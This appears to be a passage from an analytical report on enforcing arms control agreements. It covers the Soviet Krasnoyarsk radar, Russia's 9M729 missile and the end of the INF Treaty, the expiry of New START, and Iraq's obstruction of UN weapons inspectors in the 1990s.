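The United States then applied the threat to START, the treaty under negotiation to cut long-range nuclear weapons. When a review of the ABM Treaty failed in August 1988, the United States announced that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The United States also said it might declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the injured side suspend or end the treaty. The Defense Department wanted that declaration, but the State Department opposed it, and Reagan never made it.

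### The admission and the demolition

In a letter to President Bush in September 1989, Gorbachev dropped his conditions and promised to take the radar down. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, which was hard to believe because he had signed the memo on bargaining over the radar two years earlier.

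Demolition began around May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). By then Washington had quietly relaxed its condition for signing START, requiring only that Moscow accept the demolition terms and make reasonable progress. The two presidents signed the treaty in July 1991. Washington also softened the demolition terms. In 1988 its negotiators had demanded that even the foundations be blown up, but in 1992 it agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left into a furniture factory. The factory seems never to have opened, and satellite photographs from 2017 showed that the radar was completely gone.

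The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 for unrelated reasons, and no treaty now forbids the newer early-warning radar that Russia later built in the same district. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) described that radar as almost complete.

### Soviet countercharges and the American reinterpretation

The Soviet Union also complained about American compliance. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain with large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Neither site was on the edge of American territory. The United States answered that both stations predated the treaty and it was entitled to modernize them. The Soviet objection had some basis, because the treaty's modernization clause refers only to ABM systems and their components, according to the text held by the University of Minnesota Human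 Rights Library. But both sides had known about these stations in 1972, whereas Krasnoyarsk was a new site. Shultz also turned down Shevardnadze's request to send experts to Thule, although the Soviet Union had let members of Congress into Krasnoyarsk.

The Reagan administration weakened the American position more seriously in October 1985, when it announced a "broad" interpretation of the treaty that would permit testing of space-based defences using new technology, such as lasers. This would have helped Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Bunn argues that the broad reading contradicted what officials had told the Senate when it approved the treaty in 1972. In 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the president keep to the interpretation he and the Senate shared at ratification.

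The new interpretation made it easier to accuse Washington of enforcing one part of the treaty while loosening another. It also gave Moscow, which wanted the treaty to restrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, a stronger reason to settle, because the radar gave Reagan an argument for building missile defences. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that Shevardnadze's admission removed that argument, as he had probably intended.

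### The other disputes of the 1980s

From 1984 the Reagan administration reported many other Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and the administration said that the Soviet SS-25 was a forbidden second type. It also objected that Soviet engineers encrypted the radio data from missile tests, which made the treaty harder to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued that Moscow was exploiting loopholes in both cases, and questioned the evidence that Soviet nuclear tests had broken the agreed limits. Neither side ratified SALT II, and the dispute over it mattered much less in practice after Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

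Washington also accused Moscow of testing air-defence and anti-missile equipment together, and of moving parts of two anti-missile radars from a test range to the city of Gomel. In 1985 the two sides reached a partial understanding on such testing. In 1987 the Soviet government let American officials inspect the Gomel equipment, and it later destroyed the equipment. The broadest charge, that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defence, remained unproven.

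### Why the violation was reversed

The National Institute for Public Policy mainly credits American persistence. Two administrations refused every partial solution until Moscow had no more compromises to offer. Persistence explains why the Soviet Union demolished the buildings instead of only emptying them, but the United States had to give up little to persist. When holding out would have meant giving up the INF Treaty, Reagan signed the treaty despite the radar. Persistence also failed over biological weapons, though American and British leaders appealed to Moscow repeatedly.

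The case against the radar was easier to make than one against a biological laboratory. Photographs showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites could later confirm its destruction. Even prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly rejected the Soviet explanation. Because the treaty had only two parties, the United States did not need anyone else's vote. NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but doubted that it was part of a nationwide defence, and they might have accepted less than full correction.

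The radar also had little military value. Podvig points out that the only American missiles able to exploit the northeastern gap were Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific, which were not suited to a first strike against Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet leadership lost more prestige than military capability. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* called the dispute a matter of "face", which helps to explain why Moscow held on to the radar for six years.

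Gorbachev's change of policy was probably necessary. He wanted START, better relations with the West and more control over his generals, aims to which his predecessors had given much lower priority. But his reforms cannot be the whole explanation, because his government denied having biological weapons less than a year after it admitted to the radar. The reforms mattered most because they came before the radar was working. Construction began in 1981 or 1982, and at the usual Soviet pace it would have finished between 1986 and 1989. Gorbachev stopped it in October 1987, so it is unknown whether US persistence could have removed a working radar.

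## Responding while the violator denies it: Russia and the INF Treaty

Russia has never admitted that its 9M729 cruise missile violated the INF Treaty, although the Soviet government eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. Russia refused until late 2017 to acknowledge that the missile existed. American officials pressed Russia for six years, first in private and then in public, but Russia kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

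### What the treaty banned

The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not ban missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters in November 2018.

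Inspectors could visit listed bases, storage centres and test sites at short notice, and each side kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. These inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The National Institute for Public Policy argues that ten years was too short. Continuing the inspections might have helped a little, but inspectors never had the right to go anywhere they liked, and Russia could have built a new cruise missile at a plant they were not watching.

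### Two tests that each looked lawful

According to Coats, Russia began developing the 9M729 in secret in the mid-2000s. Novator, the bureau that designed it, was also working on similar missiles that the treaty allowed. Flight tests began in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a range in western Russia.

The treaty let each side test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a launcher on land, provided the launcher was fixed in place, used only for tests and distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles. The United States alleges that Russia exploited this exception. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which looked like a lawful test of a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which looked like a lawful test of a short-range ground missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that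 could fly to banned ranges from a mobile launcher.

To prove the violation, analysts had to show that the same missile had flown in both kinds of test. The short flights did not make the missile legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before its fuel ran out. But a cruise missile can change direction or land with fuel left, so analysts can learn little about its maximum range from a single flight. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known about the tests since 2008. The United States learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

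The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this method partly explains why the Obama administration never published "smoking gun" evidence. No single picture or flight record would have exposed the 9M729 as photographs did the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States has still not released the flight data, so outsiders have to take part of its account on trust.

### From suspicion to accusation

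The Obama administration told members of Congress about the tests in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and Obama wrote to Putin proposing talks on bringing Russia back into compliance.

Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate debated it. The difficulty of identifying the missile fairly explains the delay before 2011. But neither explanation accounts for the year and a half between the briefings to Congress and the first approach to Moscow, because the Senate had approved New START in December 2010 and by late 2011 officials were worried enough to brief Congress.

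Russia first answered that it had looked into the matter and considered the case closed. When the two governments met in September 2014, Russian delegates denied any violation, complained that the Americans had given them no details, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself.

### The choices in 2014

Obama could keep talking, impose sanctions, build matching weapons or leave the treaty, and he mostly kept talking. His officials thought the treaty still served American and European security. In December 2015, Gottemoeller argued that exposing the violation had restrained Russia, which had not yet deployed the missile. Russia deployed it a year later. The flight tests had finished only in 2015, so Russia may have waited only because the missile was not ready.

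The talks also moved slowly. The treaty's joint body for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, had not met since 2000. Either party could call a meeting, but the United States did so only in October 2016, more than two years after it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

The Republican chairmen of two House committees were among those who wanted to sanction Russia for the violation. The United States was already sanctioning Russia over Ukraine, which made it hard to penalize Russia separately for the missile. Thomas Moore, a former Senate arms control adviser, warned in War on the Rocks against even hinting that a Russian withdrawal from Ukraine would excuse the violation. The United States first imposed economic measures aimed at the missile's makers in December 2017, under Trump and more than nine years after the first tests.

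The case for building weapons to match Russia's rested on the treaty's history. In 1979 NATO had decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate, and Moore credited those deployments with persuading Moscow to give up its own missiles. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, replied that the United States did not need such weapons because it already had intermediate-range cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. Acton argued that building banned ones would give Russia "the perfect excuse" to leave the treaty and would require an ally willing to host them.

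The Pentagon studied its military options in 2014 and kept the results secret. By December 2015 it had made its response part of its general planning against Russia. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the new investments would go ahead "irrespective of Russia's decisions to return to compliance". The investments may have improved NATO's defences, but they gave Russia no reason to give up the missile, because they would continue either way. Trump corrected this in December 2017. He began research on a ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed without flight tests, and promised to end both the research and the economic measures if Russia complied.

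Acton preferred to deny Russia the benefit of its violation. He proposed giving Moscow about six months to correct it, after which the United States would test JLENS, a system of tethered airships with radar that could spot cruise missiles, in an eastern European country. If Russia deployed the missile, the United States could keep the airships there and add more interceptors. This was the most promising idea of 2014 because it threatened a specific loss by a specific date without breaking the treaty. But the airships were a poor choice. One broke loose from its mooring in Maryland in 2015, and the program soon ended.

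In 2014, Acton and Moore both opposed withdrawal from the treaty, although Moore wanted a much harsher response than Obama's. Only Russia had a banned missile nearly ready, so it alone stood to gain immediately from the end of the ban.

American leaders also doubted that the missile mattered much militarily. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation could undermine every arms control agreement if it was allowed to stand, but that it gave Russia no "significant military advantage". Both statements may have been true, but the second made it harder to justify an expensive response.

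### Persuading allies without showing the evidence

The 2014 charge did not name the missile or describe the evidence. Analysts outside government spent the next three years guessing. Some suspected the R-500, a cruise missile already in service, and others the RS-26, a ballistic missile that Russia had tested at both intermediate and intercontinental ranges. American officials eventually ruled out both.

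The United States gave Russian officials more detail than it gave the public, including the names of the companies involved, the internal designation of the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. Russia kept asking for more, and Coats thought it was trying to find out how the United States had detected the missile. Moore pointed out in 2014 that without inspections to produce evidence governments could share, the United States could do little more than assert that a violation had occurred.

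Allies were therefore slow to endorse the charge. At their September 2014 summit, NATO leaders called on Russia to comply with the treaty but did not accuse it of a violation. In December 2017 they urged Russia to answer questions about the missile. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment".

Trump announced on October 20, 2018 that the United States would withdraw, before NATO had adopted the American finding. Coats then travelled to Brussels to explain the decision to NATO officials, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). On November 30 his office published the account of the two kinds of test, and on December 4 NATO's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty. The allies may have responded to the evidence, the approaching withdrawal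 or both, but they fully supported the United States only after it had decided to leave.

Some of the secrecy was probably unnecessary. When the Trump administration published the missile's designation in November 2017, Russia stopped denying that the missile existed and said instead that its range was legal. Flight data could reveal what American sensors can detect, but the designation, which Russia already knew, was much less sensitive. If Washington had released the designation in 2014, Russia would have had to defend the missile's range three years sooner.

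### Russia's countercharges

Russia said that three American programs broke the treaty. Its weakest charge was about rockets the United States uses as targets in missile defence tests. One of these rockets flew about 1,000 kilometres. The treaty covered only missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and the targets never carried warheads. The treaty also expressly allowed the use of old rocket stages for research.

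Russia's complaint about armed drones had some support in the treaty's wording, which defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays aloft by aerodynamic lift. A drone roughly fits that description. The Congressional Research Service answers that a drone has a remote pilot and, like an aircraft, lands after releasing its weapons. That is the more sensible reading of a text written before armed drones were in use.

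The third charge was more serious. Aegis Ashore, a missile defence site in Romania that became operational in 2016, keeps its interceptors in a version of the Mk-41 launcher. American warships also use the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have ranges the treaty banned for land-based missiles. American officials said the Romanian launchers lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service found no violation, because the land-based launcher had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile. But it called the treaty's definitions "somewhat circular" and doubted that Russia could see the difference between the two versions. On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. The Pentagon said this launcher differed from the ones in Romania. The test made Russia's worry look more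 reasonable, though it did not prove an earlier violation.

Moore pointed out in 2014 that Russia could have taken its countercharges to the Special Verification Commission at any time but had not. The countercharges still helped Russia, because they made a one-sided violation look like a dispute between two parties with similar records.

### The ultimatum and the withdrawal

On December 4, 2018, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. At talks in Geneva on January 15, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

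On January 23, Russia displayed the canister of its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés. Russian officials said the missile was longer than an older, legal one because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. Russia had earlier put the 9M729's maximum range at less than 480 kilometres. American and other NATO officials stayed away, correctly arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. But the United States could have let Russian experts inspect its launchers in Romania without accepting the canister as proof, and so weakened Moscow's best countercharge.

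The 60 days ended without an agreement. On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day. The treaty ended on August 2.

### Did withdrawal punish Russia?

The argument that the US withdrawal penalized Russia depends on what Russia wanted from the treaty. Russian leaders had complained for years that China, Iran and Pakistan could have intermediate-range missiles while Russia could not. They could have withdrawn legally with six months' notice. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, believed they stayed in to keep the United States constrained while they secretly built their own force. If so, the US withdrawal removed a constraint that Russia valued. Withdrawal also freed the United States to develop similar missiles for use against China, which had never joined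 the treaty, and Trump gave this as one of his reasons.

Acton argued in 2014 that US withdrawal would do Moscow "a big favor", since Russia would avoid the diplomatic damage of ending the treaty itself and could deploy its missile openly. Much of what happened from 2019 onward supports him. NATO announced before the treaty lapsed that it would not "mirror what Russia does" and had no plans for new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, so Russia knew that the most painful response was unlikely. The US Army did not take its new intermediate-range launcher, Typhon, to the Philippines until 2024, five years after the withdrawal, though Russia's angry reaction suggests that the deployment did hurt.

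In 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had also launched the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. The officials said one of these missiles flew 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such launches, but if the figure is right, Russia's claim about the 9M729's range was false.

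Withdrawal was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and it left Russia with its missile and a head start of about a decade. Staying in the treaty would not have restored compliance either, because by 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions and was ignoring the limit. The better opportunity came between 2013 and 2016, when a deadline backed by a specific penalty might have kept Russia from deploying the missile.

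### The moratorium Russia offered and withdrew

After the treaty ended, Putin said Russia would not deploy intermediate-range ground-launched missiles as long as the United States did not. NATO rejected the offer almost immediately (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The allies had good reason, since Russia had already deployed the 9M729 and denied that the moratorium covered it. In October 2020 Putin made a broader proposal that addressed the 9M729.

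Specialists still disagree about whether the West missed a chance. The Moscow Times' *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change* (2025) quotes Pavel Podvig, who thinks that serious talks on the 2020 proposal might even have averted the war in Ukraine. In the same article, another analyst, Massicot, blames Russia's missile for the treaty's collapse and accuses Moscow of shifting the blame to the West. Averting the war is a lot to expect of a missile agreement, given how much else Russia wanted from Ukraine. But talks would have had few downsides and could have tested whether Russia would accept inspections.

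Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025, citing American deployments. An analysis published by the Russian International Affairs Council attributed the decision partly to those deployments, but also to Russia's own missile programs and its leaders' "special affection" for the Oreshnik.

### The loss of the other treaties

Other agreements were failing over the same years. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped tanks, artillery and aircraft. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended their own participation. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The United States withdrew in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia followed in 2021.

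That left New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but said that Russia would keep to the limits. The United States responded in kind, revoking Russian inspectors' visas and ending its sharing of data on the location of its missiles (Dodge 2025, *Next Steps in Arms Control*). Dodge, a critic of the treaty at the National Institute for Public Policy, doubts that Moscow cared. Acton had given a reason in 2014, when he warned against retaliating through New START. He argued that Russian analysts can learn about American forces from American newspapers, while Russia's press is much less forthcoming. Losing the inspections therefore hurt the United States more.

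It also made compliance harder to judge. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Dodge objects that the department could not know the number was small without inspections. Her point is fair, although a large increase in missiles or submarines would have been hard to hide from satellites. She wants the United States to punish Russia's violations by helping to defeat it in Ukraine. That would hurt Russia, but to end the penalty, Russia would have to give up the war as well as return to compliance.

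New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his administration never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). It wanted a new agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part at that stage, saying the United States and Russia had to cut their larger arsenals first.

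### What limits remain

No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February 2026 that Russia would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did, but neither side can inspect the other. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty still forbids nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and the NPT, the BWC and the CWC remain in force. Six months after New START expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

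On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits and described no steps toward any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

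## Getting inspectors past obstruction: Iraq, 1991 to 1998

After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere they chose in Iraq, whereas American inspectors in the INF dispute had no right to look for the 9M729 in Russia. Iraq obstructed the UN inspectors for more than seven years. It had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons by the end of 1991, but the inspectors could never confirm this.

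### What the Security Council demanded

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 687*, adopted on April 3, 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and any material or equipment for making nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of each item. Inspectors would then remove the items, destroy them or supervise their destruction.

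The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programs, and gave the nuclear program to the IAEA. Both agencies could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others that UNSCOM designated. In August 1991 the Council required "immediate, unconditional, and unrestricted" access in Resolution 707. That October it approved a plan for long-term monitoring, which Iraq refused to accept for two years.

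The IAEA needed the wider powers because its inspectors had checked Iraq's declared reactors before the war and missed a secret program to enrich uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later became its director general, compared the agency to "a beat cop with a blindfold", according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings.

Iraq accepted the terms within three days. Refusal or a serious breach could restart the war, and the UN ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that a government is more likely to violate an agreement it was forced to accept, and that full openness was unlikely from the start because Saddam remained in power.

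### How Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Iraq's first declaration, on April 18, 1991, listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having a biological weapons program. The omissions were deliberate. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

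In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had left out of its weapons declaration. The resolution required international supervision, but Iraqi soldiers and engineers blew up missiles and warheads without it and buried the remains in the desert. In March 1992 Iraq admitted to 89 more missiles and additional chemical weapons, and said most of them no longer existed. It later told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records because it hadn't expected to have to prove the destruction.

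Iraq also lied about the destruction after admitting to it. It produced a document stating that 15 missile warheads had been destroyed at Nibai on July 9, 1991. According to UNSCOM's account, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads there and no sign of destruction. Iraqi officials also gave a false date for the destruction of some missile launchers, and for six years coached staff to repeat it to inspectors. But UNSCOM found that some of Iraq's other accounts were correct, so it could not disregard them all.

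Iraqi officials often kept inspectors out of important sites or stopped them from leaving. In September 1991 an IAEA team found a large collection of documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the papers, and when the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq held the team in the site's car park for four days.

By 1997 Iraq was declaring whole categories of sites off limits. In September and October it turned inspectors away from three places it called "presidential sites", and later extended the ban to eight. Also in September, inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping cans of ash into a river.

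### How the Security Council responded

The United Nations chronology of the inspections records dozens of confrontations, most of which ended with a statement or resolution from the Council.

| Date | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Held inspectors in a car park | The Council's president threatened enforcement action | Iraq let the team leave with the documents |
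| July 1992 | Kept inspectors out of the Agriculture Ministry | The Council declared a "material and unacceptable breach" | Inspectors entered after about three weeks, but Iraq had probably removed material |
| January 1993 | Barred UNSCOM's aircraft | The Council warned of "serious consequences"; the United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq | Iraq let the flights resume |
| June 1996 | Barred inspectors from sites linked to concealment | The Council found a "clear violation" but made no threat | Iraq blocked another team the next day; UNSCOM agreed to special rules for "sensitive" sites |
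| October and November 1997 | Ordered American inspectors to leave | The Council restricted travel by the officials responsible | The Americans returned after Russia negotiated a deal |

*A Chronology of Diminishing Response* (Saiontz, 1997) traces how the Security Council's language weakened. Governments understood "material breach" as permission for member states to use force. The Council last used the phrase in June 1993, when Iraq refused to let UNSCOM install cameras at missile test stands. In March 1996, after Iraq had delayed inspectors at several sites, the Council expressed "growing concern" where it had once expressed "grave concern".

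The members disagreed about how much pressure to apply. Russia, Italy and Denmark privately objected to the air strikes of January 1993, and even Britain and France seemed to think one American attack was excessive. Later, France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq's partial compliance by easing sanctions. The travel restrictions of November 1997, imposed after Saiontz wrote, were a new penalty, but a mild one for a government that was expelling inspectors.

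The stronger responses produced quicker results, though Iraq usually conceded only the point in dispute. After the air strikes of 1993, Iraq let UNSCOM's flights resume, but within five months it was refusing the cameras. American officials called the pattern "cheat and retreat". Delay alone could also defeat an inspection if the evidence was easy to move. A missile factory would still be there after three weeks, but inspectors looking for documents could lose them within an hour, which is enough time for a few people to empty a filing cabinet.

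### What the inspectors destroyed

By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some of them empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements* (1998). A British minister told Parliament in December 1997 that UNSCOM could account for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq was known to have acquired (Hansard, 1997). The Project on Defense Alternatives counts 16 demolished buildings in the nuclear programme, eight of them probably at Al-Atheer, a weapons design centre. Saddam had to choose between explaining that site honestly and losing it, and he let the inspectors destroy it.

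### The biological program and Kamel's defection

The biological program was the hardest to find because its plants could pass for civilian ones. In August 1991, Iraq admitted only to defensive research. In April 1995, an expert panel convened by UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had run a full-scale biological weapons program, and UNSCOM reported that Iraq had failed to account for 17 of 22 tons of material. On July 1, Iraq admitted making biological agents for offensive use but denied putting them into weapons.

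Kamel fled to Jordan five weeks later. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would tell the inspectors, so they listed what he knew and disclosed it first. Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had begun a crash program to build a nuclear bomb within six months, and that it had done more work on VX, a nerve agent, than it had declared.

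To put the blame on Kamel, officials packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on his farm and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit that its biological program existed before Kamel defected. His defection exposed the finished weapons and produced the documents. Dick Cheney, the US vice president from 2001 to 2009, took the episode as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) likewise credits the defection with exposing most of the program, but the sequence of events supports a more modest claim. Smithson fairly argues that UNSCOM disproved the common belief that biological inspections cannot work, but UNSCOM needed four years in a defeated country and powers that BWC members have never granted to anyone. The main production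 plant, Al-Hakam, stood until UNSCOM had it destroyed in mid-1996.

The CIA concluded in a 2004 review that in August 1995, after Kamel's defection, Iraq had genuinely tried to admit what it had hidden, and that its major concealment operations ended that year. At the time, the admissions made Western analysts more suspicious, because they took them as proof of how well Iraq could hide things. Iraq was also still not being honest about missiles. The analysts had further reason for suspicion that November, when Jordan intercepted missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq. UNSCOM confirmed that Iraqi authorities had been buying such parts secretly, and recovered others from the Tigris.

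### Spying and the presidential sites

Kamel's revelations prompted UNSCOM to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much. The investigation led to the Special Security Organization, which had concealed weapons but also protected Saddam, and to his palaces, some of which were large enough to hide weapons work.

Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. According to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998), on January 13, 1998, Iraq stopped a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, and called him a spy, which the United States denied. The general charge had substance, whether or not it was true of Ritter. The United States was covertly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on earlier research, write that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A palace map that helped inspectors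 find documents could also help an assassin find Saddam.

The spying gave the CIA information about Saddam's security, but it harmed the inspections. It gave Iraq a legitimate reason to refuse inspectors access to some sites, and made it harder for UNSCOM to present itself as neutral. It cannot explain the false declarations of 1991, however, because Iraq submitted them before the first inspection.

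Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 to prevent another round of bombing. Under the memorandum he signed on February 23, Iraq again promised unrestricted access, and the UN agreed to follow special procedures at the eight presidential sites. Inspectors had entered all eight by April 4, but Iraq had months before then to remove anything incriminating, so the visits could reveal little about what the sites had held.

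The agreement also did not close the gaps in Iraq's accounts. Early in 1998, UNSCOM's experts unanimously judged that Iraq had provided too little information on VX, missile warheads and biological weapons. Laboratory tests for VX were inconclusive. According to a United Nations review (2005), one national laboratory found traces of degraded VX on warhead fragments, but Iraq disputed the finding. When three laboratories tested other fragments, only one found a possible trace of nerve agent, and it was not necessarily VX.

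### The end of inspections and Operation Desert Fox

Iraq stopped cooperating on August 5, 1998. In a recorded meeting that year, Saddam complained that Iraq had met 95 percent of the demands and that the last 5 percent might take another ten years. Under threat of attack, Iraq agreed on November 14 to let the inspectors resume work, then obstructed them again. The inspectors left on December 16, and hours later the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air and missile strikes.

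Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's research on enrichment centrifuges, recalled that the bombing was meant to force cooperation but had the opposite result. Saddam refused to readmit the inspectors, who did not return until November 2002. The National Institute for Public Policy also considers the bombing counterproductive. The inspections were already failing by December, so losing them did less harm than it would have a year earlier. Even so, the November threat had at least led Iraq to agree to cooperate again. Once the United States and Britain had carried it out, they had no inspectors in Iraq and little left to threaten short of invasion.

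The institute suggests giving future inspectors in a defeated country armed escorts with permission to use force. Escorts might have ended the standoff in the car park in minutes, but they could not have recovered records that Iraq never made. Armed foreigners entering Saddam's palaces would also have confirmed his fear that the inspections were a way to remove him.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

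After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, a large team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. It judged in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It recovered only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The group also concluded that Saddam had always intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, though it found no formal written plan to revive the banned programs. Western governments were therefore right to distrust Saddam's intentions, but they had overestimated the weapons he had.

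### Why Iraq hid its own disarmament

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) attributes Iraq's behaviour to its earlier lies, which left it facing punishment whether it admitted more or kept denying. Each new admission proved the previous declaration false and made it less likely that sanctions would be lifted. Continued denial also kept the sanctions in place, because the inspectors could see that Iraq's accounts didn't add up. Saddam also struggled to control his officials, some of whom were afraid to disclose anything, even with permission, in case it angered him.

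The events of 1995 fit this explanation well. In a meeting that May, Kamel advised against admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into warheads. After he defected, the secret was no longer worth keeping, so Iraq disclosed it to the inspectors, who then trusted Iraq less. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the dilemma but puts more of the blame on the United States, which never convinced Saddam that a full confession would end his punishment. In Lippitz and Strait's model of deterrence, a state gains little by complying if it expects to be accused anyway, and by 1998 Saddam seems to have expected that.

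Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty about whether he still had the weapons, but there is little sign that he obstructed the inspectors to create it. This was a popular explanation after the invasion, and it had some basis. Senior Iraqi officials considered Iran their main regional enemy, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s. But *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new support for the explanation in the captured records. In private, Saddam assured his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw," because he worried that even they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons.

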